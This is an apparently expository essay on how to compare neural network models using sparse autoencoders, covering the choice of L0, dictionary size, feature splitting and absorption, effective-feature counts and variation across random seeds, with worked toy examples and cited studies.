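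The training objective rewards the blending at an L0 of 5. When the researchers built an SAE from the true features and allowed it 5 active latents, its squared error was 4.88. The trained SAE, with blended latents, had an error of 2.73.

Their proof includes a small case that shows why. Two features at right angles each have strength 1. The first is on alone in 40% of inputs, both are on in another 40%, and neither is on in the rest. Only one latent may fire at a time. A latent that points exactly along the first feature makes no error when that feature is alone but misses the second feature whenever both are on, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that points along (0.6, 0.4) has a squared error of about 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are on, which lowers the average to 0.15.

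In a smaller toy model with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. Latents picked up positive amounts of features that tended to fire with their own feature, and negative amounts of features that tended not to.

Starting with an L0 above the true value did less lasting damage than starting below it. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. But an L0 that stays too high can also hurt feature recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy network that represents 22 features well in 8 dimensions. With 4 active latents, TopK SAEs recovered all 22 features on every seed. SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered 77% at a similar L0 and 15% at an L0 of about 15.

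If two models have different numbers of active features per input, the same L0 cannot be right for both. Suppose one model has 8 and the other has 14, and the researcher sets L0 to 11 for both SAEs. This is too low for the model with 14, so every latent in its SAE may be a blend of features. It is too high for the model with 8, but many of that SAE's latents should still be clean. Someone inspecting the latents could conclude that the model with 14 active features has more tangled features, when the difference comes from the choice of L0.

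### Looking for the right L0

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to find the right value without knowing the features. The researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and computes, for each, the average overlap between decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Latents that have absorbed parts of the same feature point in more similar directions, which raises c. In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, c rose sharply when L0 was too low. The bend just before this rise was at an L0 near 200 in both models, and classifiers built from a few latents also worked best there. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, so a comparison that uses them unchanged may be comparing latents that blend features.

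The method is better at excluding L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. For one Gemma layer, c is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so I doubt the method could distinguish a model whose true L0 is 180 from one whose true L0 is 220. The right L0 also depends on the dictionary. For the same 50-feature toy model, it drops to about 7.6 when the SAE has only 25 latents.

In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of λ. If this holds in real models, a plateau in L0 as λ varies would be much more informative about the model than the L0 at a single λ.

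Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the correct features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data, giving each the true L0 and the true number of features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

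### Comparing whole curves

A single matched point can also give the wrong ranking. These invented errors, as shares of variance left unexplained, come from SAEs for two models, A and B:

| L0 | Error, model A | Error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Model B appears to compress better at an L0 of 20, the models tie at 40, and model A does better at 80, even though all three comparisons correctly follow the equal-L0 rule.

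Matching on error has the same problem. Model B reaches an error of 0.26 with 20 active latents, while A needs about 26 by interpolation on logarithmic axes. At an error of 0.15, B needs 80 and A about 59. Two researchers who matched the models at different errors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which one uses more latents per input.

The answer changes again under equal λ. Suppose the penalty is λ times L0, and we choose from each model's three trained SAEs the one with the lowest sum of reconstruction error and penalty. With λ = 0.004, the chosen SAE has an L0 of 40 for A (0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36) and 20 for B (0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34), so A appears to be the denser model. With λ = 0.001, the chosen SAE has an L0 of 80 for both models, and the difference disappears.

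It is better to train SAEs at a range of L0 for each model and publish both curves of reconstruction error against L0. If one curve is lower throughout, by more than the spread between seeds, that model's activations compress better over that range. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on L0, and that is the result to report. Here, a few latents capture more of model B's variance than of A's, but A gains more from additional latents. B may have a few dominant features and a long tail of weak ones, though the curves alone can't establish this.

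The curves are comparable only if the dictionaries are the same size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. L0 also has to stay well below the width of the layer, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches that width. An L0 of 400 is more than half the width of a 768-dimensional layer but only 13% of a 3,072-dimensional one. At the low end, results at L0 values where c has started to rise sharply should count for little, since a lower error there can come from blending.

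Gao and colleagues found, using SAEs with k = 32, that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. In their fits for GPT-4, error falls faster with dictionary size at higher k, so the size of the gap between models could differ at another k.

Training a separate SAE at each sparsity level takes a lot of compute. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* instead trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at every number of active latents up to 128, which gives a curve of reconstruction error against L0. On Gemma-2 2B, it matched or beat SAEs trained separately at each sparsity level. However, all points on the curve share one dictionary, so it can't show how the latents would change with L0.

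### A sweep of 256 runs on time-series models

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, used a sweep over the L1 penalty λ to defend a claim about what a model does not contain. The models are small, one-layer versions of PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use and road traffic. They cover eight datasets, with four forecast lengths for each. Yıldırım trained SAEs with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as the feed-forward layer has dimensions, all with λ = 0.01.

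Yıldırım found no evidence of strong superposition in the layer. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% in forecast error on average. The argument is that if the layer held many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should separate them and preserve the forecasts better. Multiplying the most active latents by five also changed the forecasts little.

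To check whether λ = 0.01 had suppressed features that a weaker penalty would reveal, Yıldırım trained SAEs at λ of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with the smallest and largest dictionaries, for all 32 combinations of dataset and forecast length (256 runs in total). L0 rose steadily as λ fell, and Yıldırım concluded that the absence of superposition was not an artefact of the penalty.

The sweep rules out an SAE that keeps only a few latents active whatever the penalty, and shows that the larger dictionary can use more latents when the penalty is lower. But L0 should rise as λ falls whether or not the model has superposition. Yıldırım reports the tests that are relevant to superposition (the effect of dictionary size on forecasts, the dead latents and the interventions) only at λ = 0.01.

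The four values of λ also leave a large gap, with most of the useful range between 0.01 and 0.001. At λ = 0.1, almost no latents are active. At λ = 0.0001, the large dictionary has 61–80 active latents on the five datasets where the layer has only 32 dimensions, so good reconstruction is easy. On those datasets, L0 rises from 7–9 at λ = 0.01 to 24–33 at λ = 0.001.

At λ = 0.01, some of the SAEs have almost no active latents. For one traffic forecast, the smallest dictionary has an L0 of 0.3, so at least 70% of inputs activate no latent and get the same constant reconstruction. Yet replacing the layer's activations with these reconstructions raises forecast error by only 3%, compared with 12% for replacing them with zeros. If a mostly constant output does so little harm, the forecasting test has little power to detect missing features. In many other cases the test can detect even less, because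 zeroing the whole layer raises the error by only a few percent or slightly lowers it.

Yıldırım's best evidence that a larger dictionary barely helps is the shortest electricity forecast. Zeroing the layer there raises the error by 131%, so the layer clearly matters, but the increase is 3.3% with the smallest dictionary and 2.9% with the largest, which has eight times as many latents. In the traffic forecast of the same length, however, the larger dictionary cuts the increase from 3.0% to 1.2%. The average of 0.214% over all 32 cases hides this improvement.

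Using the same λ also confounds comparisons between dictionary sizes. On one of the electricity-transformer datasets, the largest dictionary has about half the reconstruction error of the smallest (0.0085 versus 0.0165), but it also has a higher L0 (10.4 versus 4.6). The improvement could come from the extra active latents, the larger dictionary or both.

Dead latents are another possible reason for a flat result. In three of the four traffic settings, between 55% and 66% of the large dictionary is dead. Yıldırım reads unused latents as a sign that there is nothing more to find, but they can also result from a failure of training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dictionary size had no measurable effect on error in its sparsest SAEs, and suggests this could be because training failed to revive their dead latents.

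Yıldırım acknowledges that other penalties or training methods might recover stronger sparse structure, and claims only that competitive forecasting doesn't require superposition. A stronger test would compare the dictionaries at several matched L0 values, between about 5 and 25 for the narrow layers, and repeat the forecasting test at each.

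## Dictionary size and how features are counted

Papers sometimes treat the number of latents in a dictionary as the number of features in the model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) counts 82,525 features across 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Only 189 lie close to any of their layer's 50 main axes of variation, and the paper presents this as proof of massive superposition. But the feature count, about 4,600 per layer, depends heavily on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

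### Why alive latents are not features

A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks where a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, to use an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). This is called feature splitting. The feature count goes from one to three while the model stays the same, and the larger dictionary may have no latent for punctuation in general.

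Small dictionaries can wrongly merge separate features into one latent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a latent from a 4,096-latent SAE that fires on the word "transform" and also on questions about the robots in the Transformers films. The paper's 131,072-latent SAE for the same model has separate latents for the film franchise and for electrical transformers.

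In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs that a more specific latent covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names and a latent for "Lily". If both fire on "Lily", the sparsity penalty applies to two active latents. If the Lily latent's direction also includes the female-name direction, the general latent can stay silent on that name, and the penalty applies to only one. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty is lower, so training favours absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower latents represents "none of the other subcategories".

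Absorption can distort a comparison even when the number of alive latents doesn't change. If female names make up 2% of tokens, and latents for specific names fire instead of the general latent on 1.5% of tokens, the general latent's density falls from 2% to 0.5%. A second model whose SAE learned no name-specific latents would appear to use the feature four times as often.

Dictionary size also limits how many features an SAE can count. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simple model of SAE training in which every feature is either on or off and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best use of N latents is then to learn the N most frequent features. If SAEs with 16,384 latents are trained on two models, one with 20,000 features and the other with 60,000, both SAEs use all their latents and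 the alive counts are equal. The difference would show up in the reconstruction error instead, since the second SAE leaves out more features.

A much larger dictionary avoids the ceiling but tends to produce more dead latents. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on a model that outlines tumours in brain scans, using 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Larger dictionaries encouraged splitting and left a substantially higher share of latents dead. So, as with Yıldırım's time-series models, an alive count that stops growing doesn't show that the SAE has found every feature.

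### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by moving latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents and the same sparsity penalty. For each latent in the larger SAE of a pair, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was above 0.7, they called the latent a "reconstruction latent", meaning that it carries information the smaller SAE already has. They called the others "novel latents".

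*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same SAEs, counts 657 novel latents and 879 reconstruction latents in the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. Adding each latent by itself to the smaller SAE lowered the reconstruction error for 628 (96%) of the novel latents and 281 (32%) of the reconstruction latents. Most reconstruction latents made the error worse because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35.

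So the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether, and doubling the dictionary did more than split old latents. But the larger SAE used 879 latents to cover roughly what at most 768 had covered before. The exact division depends on the cutoff, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Even between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, only 94% of latents are above the 0.7 cutoff.

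The eight SAEs, all trained on one layer of one model, also show how much dictionary size alone can change a basic statistic. L0 was 35.2 for the smallest dictionary and 43.9 for the largest. Mean activation density, which is L0 divided by the number of latents, fell from 4.6% to 0.045%, about a hundredfold difference.

To test whether the latents of a large dictionary are basic units, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents using about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model correctly picked that latent's description out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of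 an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that many latents in the large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. However, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the combinations don't account for everything in the large dictionary.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of features. They call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task. This is good advice when the task has a score, such as how well a latent detects a topic. Counting a model's features has no such score, so researchers can't choose a size for it this way.

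### Do the same latents come back in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that a model's representations are sums of basic features, only a few of which are active on any input, and prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity then recovers the most common ones. The feature i is recovered by a dictionary of m latents if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs with the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many features. In simulations SAEs recovered far more than this.

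The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, at the same 0.7 cutoff.

Features lost to splitting can return in larger dictionaries. In one test, the best latent for detecting words that start with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, because latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over, but it improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come largely from setting L0 too low, so comparing dictionary sizes at a single low L0 could overestimate it.

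These results make it more plausible that there is a definite set of features to count, at least in embedding models, but the size of a dictionary still doesn't tell us how many there are. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist, and larger dictionaries kept adding rarer and narrower latents. Counting persistent latents would be more informative than counting alive ones, but it would still cover only features common enough for the smallest dictionary to learn.

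### Sample size and threshold

A rare latent is easy to miss. If it fires on each token independently with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

which is 63% for one million tokens and over 99.99% for ten million. With 10,000 such latents, the first sample would show about 6,300 alive and the second nearly all of them.

Real tokens aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A latent for a particular chemical may fire ten times in one document and then not for millions of tokens. If it fires once per million tokens on average, but always in bursts of ten, a sample of one million tokens contains an average of 0.1 bursts, and the chance of seeing the latent drops to about 10%. With ten million tokens, the chance rises to 63%. Two samples with the same number of tokens can therefore give different alive counts if one has fewer, longer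 documents.

A threshold above zero doesn't remove the noise. For example, a latent whose true density equals a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ fires ten times per million tokens on average, but in about 46% of samples of that size it fires nine times or fewer. If many latents have densities near the cutoff, chance determines which of them are counted as alive, and a small shift in density between two models can move thousands of latents across the cutoff. It is safer to use the same large sample for both models and plot how many latents exceed each density, which shows whether the alive counts differ at every cutoff or only at one.

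### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues avoid a cutoff by weighting latents according to how much they are used. First, add up each latent's activations over the sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. Then compute the entropy of the shares and take its exponential:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  F = exp(H(p))

F is the number of effective features. It equals the number of latents, D, if all latents have the same share of the activation, and 1 if a single latent has all of it. The measure of superposition is F divided by the layer's width, N. Bereska and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the layer carries more features than it could without interference.

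In the four-latent SAE from the first section, the activations over the five inputs add up to 6, 6, 4 and 0. Their shares of the total are 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 and 0, the entropy is about 1.08, and F is about 2.95. The layer has two dimensions, so F/N is about 1.48.

Rare latents have little influence on F. If a larger sample reveals 1,000 new latents that together have a thousandth of the total activation, the alive count rises by 1,000, but an F of 5,600 rises by only about 35. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found that F settled after about 20,000 text samples. In one of its MLP layers, 21,000 of the SAE's 32,768 latents fired at least once, but they put F at 5,600. The layer has a width of 512, so F gives 11 effective features per dimension, while the alive count would give 41. F is also uncertain here, since the paper gives a figure of 10,000 for what appears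 to be the same layer.

F is one choice from a family of diversity measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to common items. This choice can change which SAE appears to use more features. For example, one SAE might have a latent with half the total activation and 100 others that share the rest equally, while a second has ten equally used latents. Counting nonzero latents gives 101 for the first SAE and 10 for the second, and F gives 20 and 10. The next measure in the family, 1/Σpᵢ², gives about 4 and 10, which reverses the order.

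F also doesn't correct for splitting. If a latent with share p splits into m equally used parts, the entropy rises by p ln m, which multiplies F by mᵖ. In the four-latent example, splitting the first latent in two raises F from 2.95 to 3.83. Splitting every latent in two doubles F, which could push F/N above 1 in a layer with no superposition.

To validate F, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compress 20 known features into five dimensions. They compared the F measured with a 40-latent SAE to a reference value calculated from the toy model's weights, and found a correlation of 0.94. This supports using F to rank toy models. It is weaker evidence for the absolute values, because the correlation would be just as high if every F were doubled.

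They also checked whether F keeps growing with the dictionary. The test networks had 64 hidden neurons and solved three small logic tasks, and the dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.1 or more, F levelled off. With λ = 0.01, it rose over the whole range, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. The plateau is a good sign for small networks with a limited number of features, but a language model may not level off at the same λ.

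### Are counts comparable under identical settings?

Bereska and colleagues accept that F depends on the SAE and shouldn't be taken as a literal count. They claim that comparisons remain valid if both networks get the same SAE settings, because a change of settings "shifts all measurements systematically". They rely on this when they compare standard and adversarially trained networks, where F rose in some cases and fell in others.

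The argument works if the error is similar for both networks. For example, if splitting inflates both values of F by 40%, the ratio between them is still correct. The toy models and the plateau give some evidence that the errors are similar. The two embedding models tested by Peng and colleagues also had similar shares of directions persist, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron.

Dictionaries of the same size may not split two models' features equally. Michaud and colleagues show that a feature's shape can matter. Some features vary in more than one dimension, such as GPT-2 small's circle for the days of the week. An L1-penalised SAE can keep lowering its loss on a circle by adding latents, each covering a shorter arc. In their experiment, a single circle took dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. In a simulation with one feature of this general kind and many simple on-off features,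 an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one feature.

Two hypothetical models each have an SAE with 4,000 latents. Model A has 1,200 on-off features. Model B has 1,000 features, 100 of them circles, and its SAE covers each circle with 30 latents. All features within a model have the same total activation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
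| True features | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Alive latents | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| Effective features F | 1,200 | 1,405 |

Model B's circles have a tenth of the activation, so splitting multiplies F by 30^0.1, or about 1.4. Both statistics rank the models in the wrong order, even though the settings are identical. F is much closer to the truth than the alive count.

When the points in the toy experiments also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped using extra latents to cover the shape. Two models that both represent the days of the week could therefore get different counts if the distance is fixed in one and varies in the other. Michaud and colleagues leave open how often real SAEs behave this way.

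Splitting does vary between real sets of activations. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs on the layers of a model that writes chemical formulas as text. They compared dictionaries 8 and 16 times the layer's width. In layer 1, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents reappeared almost unchanged in the larger one, but only 55–65% did in the deeper layers. All the layers have the same width and the SAEs had the same recipe, so doubling the dictionary can change the latents more in some layers than in others, and it can also change them more in some models than in others.

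The same sparsity penalty can also have unequal effects. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a family of related features, such as apple, banana and pear, that share a common "fruit" direction. An SAE can spend one latent on the shared direction or one on each active member. If the shared latent leaves an error of α² for every member, k active members cost kα² + λ the first way and kλ the second. The costs are equal at

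λ = α²k/(k − 1)

With two active members, the SAE switches from separate latents for the fruits to one latent for fruit as λ rises past 2 when α is 1, or past 0.5 when α is 0.5. At λ = 1, it would therefore have separate latents for a model with α = 1 and one latent for a model with α = 0.5. Without rescaling, activations ten times as large would also reduce the effective L1 penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the setting at which F never levelled off.

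As a partial remedy, Bereska and colleagues suggest treating latents that always fire together as pieces of one feature. This would miss many ordinary splits. For example, Bussmann and Leask found that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE became separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one, and those fire on different tokens.

A more general check is to repeat the comparison at several dictionary sizes. If the ratio of the two models' F values stays about the same across sizes, uneven splitting is unlikely to explain it. In the invented example, the ratio would change as larger dictionaries divided the circles further.

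### Equal size or equal expansion factor

If two models have different widths, their dictionaries can have the same number of latents or the same expansion factor, but not both. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets the dictionary size as a multiple of the layer's width, and many later papers do the same.

With an expansion factor of 8, a layer 768 dimensions wide gets a dictionary of 6,144 latents, and a layer 3,072 dimensions wide gets one of 24,576. Suppose both layers represent the same 10,000 features and, for simplicity, that SAEs don't split features. The feature count then stops at 6,144 for the narrow layer but reaches 10,000 for the wide one. The wide layer appears to have more features only because its dictionary is larger.

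Using dictionaries of equal size can mislead too. If the narrow layer has 5,000 features and the wide one has 20,000, dictionaries of 6,144 latents would give counts of 5,000 and 6,144, which hides most of the difference. An expansion factor of 8 would give both counts correctly. The fairer rule therefore depends on how many features each layer has, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

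Dividing by width doesn't solve this, because F can't exceed the number of latents, so F/N can't exceed the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 4, no layer can show more than four effective features per dimension. If both dictionaries have 16,384 latents, the limit is 21 for the narrow layer and 5.3 for the wide one.

Percentages of the dictionary have the opposite bias. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the share of latents that play a specialised role in a model's computation, using SAEs with 32,768 latents for Llama-3.1-8B and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. The share was lower for Llama. The paper points out that the larger dictionary would lower the percentage even if both models had the same number of specialised latents. With 2,000 each, the share would be about 6% for Llama and 12% for Gemma. Feature splitting could lower Llama's share further, because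 each part of a split feature scores lower on the test than the whole feature would.

Training both dictionary sizes on both layers takes four SAEs and covers every comparison:

| Dictionary size | Factor for width 768 | Factor for width 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 8 | 2 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 8 |

If the wide layer has a higher F at both sizes, the result doesn't depend on giving it a larger dictionary. If its F is higher only when both layers have a factor of 8, dictionary size is the more likely explanation. If F is close to the number of latents in any of the four SAEs, that dictionary is too small to show how many features the layer has.

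## Random seeds and how many models a comparison needs

Training an SAE with a new seed can replace many of its latents while barely changing totals such as explained variance, so comparing totals and comparing latents need separate checks.

### How much the totals vary

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE type on Gemma-2-2b, with three seeds each, and scored every SAE at nine checkpoints. Chanin then measured how much of each score's variance came from the variant, the seed and the checkpoint. For explained variance and the fraction of latents that are alive, the seed's contribution rounded to zero, and all three seeds ranked the four variants in the same order. For the accuracy of classifiers that read a single latent, the seed accounted for 71% of the variance, and each seed ranked a different variant first.

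These shares are rough because they come from only three seeds, and the checkpoint share includes ordinary improvement during training. Some of the variation in benchmark scores also comes from the evaluation. When Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times, the single-latent accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.009, so two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.035 before the gap could be distinguished from evaluation noise.

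The number of dead latents varied little in the eight training runs of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), where no SAE had more than 3 out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Counts of a small, selected group of latents vary more. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the number of latents that pass the paper's test in one layer of the vision model DINOv2 ranges from 7 to 12 across five seeds.

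L0 can also vary across seeds, unless the SAE type fixes it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* includes JumpReLU SAEs with random noise added before the thresholds. Their average L0 ranged from 122 to 331 depending on the noise level, with a standard deviation across seeds of up to 5.9. Ordinary JumpReLU SAEs may vary less, but establishing a gap of five active latents between two models would take several seeds.

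Even when changing the seed barely affects the results, other details of training can. The same paper compared two training programs whose stated losses are mathematically identical. While the programs still differed in the distribution of the initial decoder weights and in a correction to the decoder's gradient, SAEs from one explained 82.8% of the variance and SAEs from the other explained 84.6%. That gap is about 16 times the spread between seeds, and running more seeds would not have revealed its cause. Both models' SAEs should therefore be trained with the same version of the same code.

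### Whether the same latents return

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

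Latents that don't reappear under a new seed can still be meaningful. One latent in the first Pythia SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activate it. Yet its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. If the second SAE had come from a different model, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that this model lacked the feature. Adding seeds helps only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

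The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small learn similar latents with a second seed. When they trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, the latents differed much more between seeds.

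Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on any token. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

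| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible of the three but has the worst reconstruction. With TopK, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

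Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Many of the unstable latents respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran". Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. This helps explain why explained variance barely changes between seeds.

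### Different latents, same totals

However, the unstable latents of one SAE lie mostly within a limited subspace of the layer, and the same subspace accounts well for those of the other SAEs, so they aren't random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs represent the same region of activation space with different axes.

A small example shows how this can leave every total unchanged. Suppose activations are spread evenly in all directions of a three-dimensional space. One SAE has six latents, which point both ways along the three coordinate axes. Another has six latents that point both ways along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are at right angles to one another. Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, with an L0 of 3 and a density of 0.5 for every latent. Yet the highest similarity between latents from the two SAEs is 2/3, so no latents match at a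 threshold of 0.7.

The researchers tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly on every seed, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a choice of axes can produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

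### Why 30% and 75% are hard to compare

The average reappearance rate is the share of one SAE's latents that have a match in another SAE, averaged over SAEs. This is the same kind of number as the 30% for Llama, but the two studies differ in almost every other way. The Llama study used a dictionary eight times as large, on a feed-forward layer of a much bigger model, while the GPT-2 study used the residual stream, which carries information between layers.

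The matching rules also differ. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues looked only at the decoder and let several latents share a match. Sharing matches seems to matter little, since both papers got almost the same result with and without one-to-one pairing, but the encoder condition could matter more.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) shows how much the matching rule can change the match rate. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold on both sides.

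With 50 million tokens, the strict rate rose to 29%. Reconstruction needed far less data. Across the paper's BatchTopK settings for Gemma, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only 0.7 percentage points less of the model's loss than the reference SAEs did.

These rates come from comparisons between different amounts of data, not different seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the SAEs started from the same initial weights. The rates might be lower if the SAEs were initialized independently.

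The amount of training data can also shift a total such as L0. With one L1 penalty on Gemma, L0 was about 1,400 after 5 million tokens and 1,290 after 500 million. A comparison of two models should use the same number of autoencoder training tokens for both.

### SAEs are not models

Repeating the SAE training shows how reliably the procedure measures a particular model. That is enough for a claim about two specific models, such as a released chat model and its base version. A claim about a training method, for example that adversarial training lowers the number of effective features, needs more evidence, because retraining the same network with a new model seed might change that number even if the method stays the same.

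Suppose a researcher trains m models with one method and s SAEs on each. The statistic from SAE j on model i is

yᵢⱼ = μ + Mᵢ + Sᵢⱼ

Here μ is the method's true average, Mᵢ is the deviation of model i from it, and Sᵢⱼ is the further deviation due to the SAE's seed. Let their standard deviations be σ_M and σ_S. Averaging everything averages the model deviations over m models but the SAE deviations over all ms SAEs, so the variance of the group mean is

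σ_M²/m + σ_S²/(ms)

Raising s shrinks only the second term. With σ_M = 6 and σ_S = 3, the same number of SAEs gives very different precision depending on how many models they cover:

| Models | SAEs per model | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 |

With one model, the standard error can't fall below 6 even with a thousand SAEs.

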